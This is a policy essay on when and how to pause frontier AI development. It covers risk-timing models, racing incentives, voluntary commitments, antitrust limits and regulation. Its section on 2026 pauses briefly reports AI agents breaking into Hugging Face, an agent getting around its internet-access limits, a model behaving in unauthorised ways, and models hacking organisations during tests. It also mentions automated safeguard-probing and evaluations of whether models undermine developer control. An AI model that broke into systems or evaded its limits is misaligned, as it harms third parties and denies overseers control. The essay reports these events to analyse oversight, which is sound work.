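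A more elaborate version separates the time until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term Bostrom leaves undefined) from any pause between building it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

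These pauses end exactly when one of the assumed research phases ends. They show that it makes sense to stop waiting when progress slows, but they aren't evidence that a real pause should last 1.3 years, because nobody has yet observed how quickly research on an AGI system would make it safer.

Bostrom draws on this model to advise moving quickly towards AGI and then slowing down before deploying it. This relies on the developer stopping. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, AGI is normally five years away, and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Deploying AGI after five years without a pause would carry a risk of about 15.5%. If developers could build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, the risk at deployment would be about 10.5%. If they built it immediately but competition prevented the pause, the risk would be 20%. Hurrying is therefore dangerous unless someone has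 arranged the later pause in advance, by agreement or by law.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which let decision-makers launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they still raise expected welfare in all eight of his scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. This favours a pause that ends when a system meets stated conditions over one that lasts for a fixed time, provided that decision-makers are free to act on the results.

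### Whose welfare counts?

The best launch date differs even among people alive today. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. Some people who would gain from haste in his model still oppose it. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. He calls accelerating AI under present circumstances "abhorrent".

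Other critics object to leaving out future generations. One commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another pointed out that living people want things that a count of healthy life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a wider moral view and wouldn't defend it as the whole truth. He added that people also care about their parents, and that this is a reason to hurry.

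Bostrom reached a very different answer in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he considered everyone who might ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would use only a small part of the time available for worthwhile lives, while extinction would lose all of it. On this view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

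The same disagreement arose when Eevee (2024), in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum for objections to a group that campaigns for a pause. One member argued that a five-year delay would not be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, because people would suffer and die while they waited for cures. The break-even rule gives the same result at any ordinary value of r. With p at 10%, such a delay would be worthwhile only if r were below about 0.0002% a year.

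Members who give future people full weight replied that extinction is worse than delay by many orders of magnitude. The critic answered that discounting the future is reasonable because the future is so hard to predict. This is only partly convincing. If something else might destroy humanity first, later benefits are less likely to arrive, and r should include that chance. But difficulty in predicting the future makes x uncertain, which is a reason to doubt claims about what a delay would achieve, not a reason to value later lives less.

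For a realistic proposal, the value of x may matter more than the ethics. The same critic said the case for a pause would be much stronger if a five-year delay lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, as other members believed it would. If the risk was 10% to begin with, so that the delay eliminated it, the delay would be worthwhile at any r up to about 2.1%. Someone who counts only living people, and so sets r at their death rate of 0.8%, could therefore support the delay too. Concern for future generations changes the conclusion only when the expected reduction in risk is small.

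People also disagree about who belongs in those future generations. Matthew Barnett, writing on the same forum, thinks it extremely unlikely that all intelligent life from Earth, including AIs, will die out in the next few decades. If AIs can have lives worth living, the future might still have value without humanity. He therefore doubts that delay is right even for a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare. Someone who values humanity's survival in particular, or who doubts that AIs can have welfare, has no reason to accept this argument.

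### Could faster growth lower the total risk?

Waiting isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that technological progress can reduce the total risk of an existential catastrophe, even if some new technologies are dangerous. Goff (2025) explains the two kinds of risk in their model. A state risk, such as the yearly risk of nuclear war, continues for as long as technology stays at a given level. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established.

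Suppose existing technologies carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and humanity needs 100 years at the present pace of development to find ways to remove it. The total risk is then about 9.5%. At twice the pace, humanity needs only 50 years, and the total risk is about 4.9%. Wealth can also help, because richer people are willing to pay more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and faster growth would make the fall come sooner.

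Transition risk can reverse this result. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who say that faster growth raises transition risk if the yearly danger grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Suppose the yearly danger quadruples when the pace doubles. The danger lasts half as long, so the total transition risk doubles. If the transition risk is about 2% at the normal pace, doubling the pace still lowers the overall risk, from about 11% to 9%. But if the transition risk starts at about 10%, doubling the pace raises the overall risk from 18% to 22%. The safest pace is then finite, but it is never zero, because existing dangers would continue indefinitely if progress stopped.

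The 2PM article calls the instinct to slow down "structurally misguided". That claim goes further than the model supports, because in the model slowing down lowers total risk whenever growth is above the safest rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", but that doesn't establish whether AI development in 2026 is above or below it.

In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a "sector-neutral acceleration", meaning faster progress in every field at once. This is a poor match for most AI proposals. A pause on frontier AI would leave people free to develop vaccines or improve the security of nuclear weapons. It would prolong existing dangers only to the extent that advanced AI would have helped to remove them.

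The benefit from wealth also depends on society buying more safety as it gets richer. Chevalier's estimate of how little the United States spends on asteroid defence is a reason to doubt that it does. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects three arguments that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period that will end in lasting safety, including one based on the Kuznets curve. If he is right and high risk continues, humanity's expected future is much shorter than *Astronomical Waste* assumes, which also weakens the case for very long delays.

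Faster progress can be worse for people alive today but better for later generations. Goff notes that it may increase short-term risk and shorten civilisation's life expectancy, although it lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. In Bostrom's 2026 model, by contrast, the people who gain from haste are those alive today.

For someone who gives future generations full weight, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a pause depends mainly on how much existing danger AI would remove. If advanced AI would end a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a one-year pause would have to lower a 10% risk from AI by about 0.09 percentage points. If the background risk were 1% a year, the pause would have to lower the risk from AI by 0.9 points.

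## Can developers hold back without being made to?

A delay that would benefit society can still be a bad choice for the company that delays, because it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Voluntary restraint works only if developers hold back despite that risk, or if something other than the law makes holding back in their interest.

### Why competition favours speed

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 10 units. If they work at the same speed, each gets 5. If one cuts its safety work to move faster, it gets 9 and its careful rival gets 1. A careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and a fast one has a 10% chance. An accident costs each developer 10 units, because customers lose trust in the whole industry, and it costs outsiders 100. The table shows what one developer can expect to earn.

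| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4.6 | −0.2 |
| Developer is fast | 7.8 | 3 |

A developer gains 3.2 units by choosing speed, whatever its rival does. It gets 7.8 instead of 4.6 if the rival is careful, and 3 instead of −0.2 if the rival is fast. Both therefore choose speed and get 3 each, although they would have got 4.6 each if both had been careful.

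Outsiders suffer most of the harm from accidents. They can expect to lose 4 units when both developers are careful and 20 when both are fast. When one developer switches from caution to speed, it gains 3.2 units, its rival loses 4.8 and outsiders lose 8. A penalty for speed or a reward for caution would make caution the better choice for both developers if it exceeded 3.2 units. So would a duty to compensate outsiders for more than 40% of their losses.

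Developers compete again with each new generation of models, so each could promise to be careful for as long as the other is. A developer that cheated would gain an extra 3.2 units once but lose 1.6 units in every later round, because both would then be racing. The promise holds if both developers value each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, they must value each round at least 82% as much.

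This kind of cooperation requires patience, an endless series of rounds, and actions that everyone can observe, and Dasdan argues that AI development doesn't meet these conditions. The first company to build superintelligence might gain so large an advantage that later rounds don't matter. Companies also can't easily see how careful their rivals are.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single decisive race to build AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution, from none to enough to guarantee safety. The team with the highest skill minus caution builds the AI first, and its level of caution is the probability that the AI is safe. The teams may be enemies to some degree, and a total enemy thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

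The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's equations, when all teams are total enemies and the range of skill is four times the possible range of caution.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's skill | 23% | 45% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. The race is also more dangerous when every team knows the others' skill. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead and can be only as careful as its lead allows. Less hostility reduces the danger. If two fully informed teams were half as hostile, the chance of disaster would fall from 23% to 12%.

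These percentages depend on invented inputs, but the result about knowledge matters for policy. Publishing how capable each company's models are could make a race worse, though companies can cooperate over repeated rounds only if they know how careful their rivals are. An outside inspector could in principle report how careful a company is without revealing how far ahead it is.

The Anh Han and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful about promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They simulate a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the risk is low, society does better if developers move fast, and a penalty on all risky work holds back useful innovation. Developers can instead choose whether to sign an agreement to work safely, and only those who sign and then break it are penalized. This arrangement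 does well in every short-term race they consider.

The two-developer example shows why a company might sign. If an agreement takes effect only when both sign, and a developer that cheats loses more than 3.2 units, each developer earns 4.6 with the agreement and 3 without it. But this depends on accidents hurting the developers. If accidents hurt only outsiders, each developer would earn 5 whether both were careful or both were fast. Neither would gain from signing, even though outsiders would lose 20 units without the agreement and only 4 with it. The agreements in Han's model are also binding once signed, which makes them much stronger than the promises AI companies have made so far.

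### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies gave the White House eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well all 16 had kept their commitments.

They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places.

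The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model. They averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta, which was among the top six overall.

These figures count only what companies have disclosed, so they may understate how much was done. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. As Wang and colleagues point out, the commitment on weights also makes little sense for signatories that mostly don't build models. The study can't show what the commitments achieved, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

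This uncertainty arises partly because much of the commitments' wording was vague and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard three-part test of accountability, which requires that others can see what an organisation does, that a competent body can make it explain itself, and that this body can impose consequences. The White House commitments provided none of these. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories the weakest in design, though the ratings are one person's judgment.

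A company can also change its promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic listed the safeguards it would need before building more capable models and pledged to pause if the safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

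The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves this way, since a team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

The revised policy relies on published goals, and Anthropic has met at least one of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to build an automated system that is as good at finding ways around the company's safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic reported success in October 2026. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal didn't require it to delay a model, so meeting it is only weak evidence that the company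 would keep a promise if doing so meant losing its lead.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back several times in 2026. Most of OpenAI's pauses followed failures of control. In July a large group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

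Anthropic held back during the same period. In July it had disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It may have been following OpenAI, but its own incidents were sufficient reason to hold back.

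OpenAI's September pause was broader. By 25 September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access, the company had stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, so the publicly known part lasted about a week. OpenAI gave no estimate of how far the pause set it back against competitors.

On 28 September the company also halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had behaved in unauthorised ways. By early December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the newest frontier model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*. The halt therefore delayed OpenAI's next model by about two months at most, though OpenAI may never have released GPT-6.1 itself.

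Anthropic postponed a model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, when the model had no known failures. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to build computing systems that better protect model weights.

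Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some new models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, and restricted its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay applies to training a model that doesn't exist yet, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats it as a delay to releasing a finished one. Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse but leaves the developer free to use it internally, including to build its successor. Postponing pretraining slows the next generation of models.

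Anthropic gives no cost in dollars for the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with six weeks of complete inactivity would still bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old pace.

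The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining and was moving on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

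There is better evidence that Anthropic moved a date. It disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties. The prospectus doesn't show how much of the delay was due to safety, or whether the time will be well spent.

Anthropic has also begun a smaller experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment and security research is exempt. Anthropic aims to slow recursive self-improvement, but the effect is likely to be modest. If a new generation took 120 days and the wait added 14 days to each, development would slow by about 10%. It would slow less if researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic also decides for itself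 which research is exempt, and a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable.

Tech Trenches reports on a longer delay that has had less attention. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei reportedly said this had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic gave up more over Mythos than it is likely to lose from a six-week delay. The Mythos delay is also the best evidence that a company will sometimes accept a large competitive loss when no law requires it.

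### Opening the doors to outsiders

Outside inspection would make restraint easier to verify. In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same promise on the same day. Neither promise required a company to delay a model. The drawback for each company was that outsiders would see its secrets and might publish embarrassing findings.

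Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. METR's work has already been useful. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff before publishing its estimate that development had doubled in speed. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase, and Anthropic made this finding public even though it was not reassuring.

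On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

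This is more access than outsiders usually get, but less than an employee has. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

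OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and said it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The publication rules are more encouraging. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, so readers will know something about what is missing.

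Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention the stronger September promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes OpenAI linking the assessments to the accord.

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. It covers audits and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its reported terms don't require anyone to slow down, which may explain why all six companies signed. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish enough for outsiders to compare the companies, which nobody could do reliably under the 2023 commitments.

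The accord could also weaken a stronger promise. OpenAI can meet a general commitment to independent assessment without giving anyone employee-level access. When a company has made two promises about the same thing, critics need to check which one it claims to have kept.

### Does caution spread?

Amodei argues for voluntary restraint on the grounds that it changes what rivals do, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that others can copy. In the two-developer example, this kind of pressure would have to be worth more than 3.2 units to make caution the better choice.

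Investors, at least, didn't punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. But as Tech Trenches points out, the company was joining major stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. So we can't tell from the price rise how much, if at all, investors rewarded Anthropic for being careful.

Amodei accepts that while staying in the lead gives a company more influence over its rivals, it also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this strategy.

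Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that Anthropic's approach encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. Since Amodei admits that the strategy also works if Anthropic is second, Mowshowitz sees less need for it to lead. He also worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits value.

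A commenter on StanislavKrym's post offers a way to compare the two positions. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, the chance of a good outcome would be 60%. If it continued and had a one in three chance of finishing first, the chance of a good outcome would be about 67%.

Stopping alone therefore looks like a mistake, but the comparison leaves out Anthropic's effect on other developers' speed. If Anthropic's participation made the race hasty enough to lower every developer's chance of success by more than seven percentage points, the world would be better off if it stopped. If its example made rivals safer instead, the case for continuing would be even stronger. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

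So far, companies have followed each other most readily when they had little to give up. OpenAI copied the promise on embedded evaluators within a day, then delivered a weaker version. All six companies signed the accord. There is much less evidence that companies follow each other when restraint means giving up a lot.

Google is a useful test because it had the chance to respond to restraint by both of its main rivals. It announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, while OpenAI's training pause was still in force. According to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026), Google restricted access at first, so it showed some caution about release. But it continued to promote rapid progress, and in late November it credited a leap in Gemini to self-improvement. Google could have read about Anthropic's pretraining delay in the October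 prospectus, but by early December it wasn't known to have made a comparable delay.

Anthropic also kept releasing models, launching Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about two weeks after it disclosed the delay to investors. This didn't break any promise, because the delay concerned future models. But Anthropic's customers hadn't yet had to go without a new product because of its restraint.

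This is a short period to judge from, and a company may hold back without announcing it. Google might still respond to Anthropic's example in 2027. If the race to the top works as Amodei hopes, rivals should adopt restraints that slow them down or cost them money, and should do so before they have an accident of their own.

A voluntary delay may be too short even if every American company copies it. The researcher Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. If he is right, six weeks is far too short. But if a few months of security work would remove most of the danger, voluntary delays could help much more. The companies don't agree on how much safety work the next models need, and each sets its own standard.

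Competition from China also limits how long American companies will wait, though they may have more time than they fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. They learn partly by training on the output of American models. If all American companies held back their releases, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap might not shrink much. A company that delays alone doesn't get this benefit, because Chinese developers can still learn from its rivals.

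### Why developers can't simply agree to wait

Both developers in the two-firm example would be better off with an agreement to be careful and a penalty for cheating. For real companies, such an agreement could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better AI models could fall under this ban because it would give customers less to choose from. It would also resemble the secret agreements companies make to limit production, usually to raise prices. A company that breaks the law can face large fines and have to pay three times the damage it caused.

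Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to stop competing for six months because competition was making AI unsafe would face a similar objection.

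The law allows other kinds of cooperation. A company can delay on its own, as Anthropic did, and a rival can decide independently to do the same. Competitors can usually share safety research and help write technical standards, as long as they don't use the process to exclude rivals or control output. They can also lobby together for a law requiring them all to wait. The legal difficulty arises when they promise each other not to train or sell a model, which is the promise most likely to end a race.

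*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a more limited agreement. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work and notifies the others, which pause similar work too. All of them resume once they have adequate safeguards. This is easier to defend than a general agreement to slow down, because it responds to a specific danger and ends once that danger is dealt with. But companies would still be agreeing to limit what they develop, and the paper identifies antitrust law as a serious obstacle.

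The proposal has four versions. In the first and weakest, each developer decides for itself when to pause, and only public pressure makes it do so. In the second, developers agree in advance when they will pause. In the third, a single auditor tests all their models. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses. The second and third would prevent cheating better than the first, but they carry more legal risk. The fourth removes most of that risk because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal.

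By November 2026, METR was working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a small step towards the third version. METR could apply similar tests to both companies without passing secrets between them. That would help with OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. But METR can't make either company pause, and the two companies haven't agreed that a failed test at one would stop work at the other.

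Government encouragement doesn't necessarily make an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that officials' informal approval protected oil companies that had acted together to raise prices. The White House Accord therefore gives its signatories no clear protection if they go further and coordinate a pause. Congress could provide that protection with a narrow exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence for some voluntary agreements made under government supervision, though a pause on AI training would be an unusual use of it. Until the law is clearer, each company has to decide alone how long it can wait.

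## What do mandatory rules gain, and what do they cost?

A law can set how long every developer must wait or which tests every model must pass. A careful company then doesn't lose customers to a rival that skips the tests, and companies don't need private agreements that might break antitrust law. In the two-developer example, a penalty on speed made caution the better choice for both developers whenever the penalty exceeded 3.2 units.

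That figure assumes the government catches every breach, and heavier fines can't fully make up for weak inspection. If the government catches half of the breaches, the penalty has to exceed 6.4 units. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 32 units, which the developer couldn't pay because the whole market is worth only 10.

Campaigners for regulation therefore ask for inspectors as well as penalties. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They wanted the government to set binding standards, and independent auditors to examine models both before companies use them internally and before they release them.

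### Why taxing the harm isn't enough

The usual economic remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm caused. If a developer pays for all the damage it causes, its interests should match society's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows why such a tax can fail when the developer and the regulator disagree about the danger.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer can sell an algorithm to all N households at once or try it on a smaller group first. Let u be what each user gains, and h the expected harm from each extra user to any one person. Immediate release benefits society only if u is greater than (N + 1)h, because the harm falls on every household and on the developer. An unregulated developer can charge users the full u and considers only the harm to itself, so it releases the algorithm whenever u is greater than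 its own estimate of h. The model also assumes that developers tend to be more optimistic than the public, so their estimate of h is lower.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people would each gain $10 from an AI tool. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that each user will cost other people $80, and an 80% chance of no harm. The expected harm is $16 per user, so releasing the tool immediately would cost society $6 per user on average. But the developer thinks the chance of harm is only 5%. If the government taxes whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $4 per user and keep $6, so it releases the tool.

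The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm in advance. A tax of $16 per user would prevent immediate release, but the developer might still run too large a trial, because it is more confident than the regulator that the trial will go well. It expects to gain $9.5 million from sales afterwards, while the regulator's estimate is $8 million. If the chance of learning the truth rises with the square root of the number of testers, the developer's preferred trial would be about 40% larger than the best one. A more elaborate tax could correct this, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. The developer would have reason to pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimists would pay less.

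Limited liability weakens a tax on actual harm even when the developer and the regulator agree on the danger. In the example, the harm would total $80 million if it occurred, but the developer might have only its $10 million of revenue to lose. If it shared the regulator's estimate, it would expect to pay $2 million and make a profit of $8 million from a release that would cost society $6 million on average.

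Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a trial with a capped number of participants. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. In the example, a trial on 10,000 people that revealed the algorithm's true effects would have an expected cost of $60,000 and an 80% chance of leading to a release worth $10 million. The developer's private beliefs no longer matter, because the developer can't release the algorithm without permission. Regulators already use such limited trials for financial products and self-driving cars.

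The result depends on having a capable regulator. In the model, the regulator knows how much users gain, and withdrawing the algorithm ends the harm. In practice, nobody can withdraw an AI system after someone has stolen or published its weights. The model also starts with a finished algorithm, so it has no remedy for damage done during training. If the regulator overestimates the danger, two-stage approval could keep a useful system off the market.

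### Should rules replace liability?

According to Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), the earlier version of the paper instead recommended combining mandatory testing with limited liability, under which a developer pays for harm up to some limit. Sergio Rebelo explained that testing every algorithm would waste effort on trivial changes, like running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill had changed colour, so the regulator should exempt algorithms close to existing ones. Liability would then discourage developers from taking reckless chances with very novel systems and push them to withdraw any that proved harmful.

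In the 2025 version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles let the regulator order withdrawal, so their remedy no longer needs liability. They now treat the limit on what a developer can pay as another reason why taxes fail. In both versions, they argue that testing should depend on how uncertain the danger is, and that banning the riskiest uses isn't enough by itself.

Amodei wants both regulation and liability. Mowshowitz quotes his view that new rules should not weaken tort law, which requires people to compensate those they wrongfully harm, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. This is stricter than California's proposed SB-813, which would give legal protection to companies that pass a licensed check. But Amodei would hold companies liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, whereas the tax in the economic model covers all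 harm.

Liability is useful even if regulators test every model, because a developer may know of a flaw that the required tests don't cover. If passing the tests protects the developer from lawsuits, it has little financial reason to fix the flaw. Liability gives it one, at least for harms it could afford to pay for.

Liability is much less effective against catastrophes. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that companies will discount such losses because they would be unable to pay anyway. Insurance is also limited. In the United States, the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and the government has to provide further cover. Only checks made before the harm occurs can deal with a loss that no company could pay for.

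### The laws already passed

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that cover frontier models. These laws mostly apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. The table compares three of the laws with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Largest fine | Start date |
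|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the largest models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if they earn over $500 million a year | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
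| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Reports on models and incidents; for larger developers, also audits and outside verification | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Not enacted |

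Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which makes developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported all three. Amodei thinks nobody knew enough about the risks in 2023 and 2024 to write more detailed rules, and that the information companies disclosed could help legislators write better ones later.

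Europe's penalties are much heavier than California's. Companies with the full set of duties under SB 53 have revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so California's largest fine for a single violation is less than one day's revenue for any of them. The European fine rises with turnover, and a developer with turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power SB 53 does not give California.

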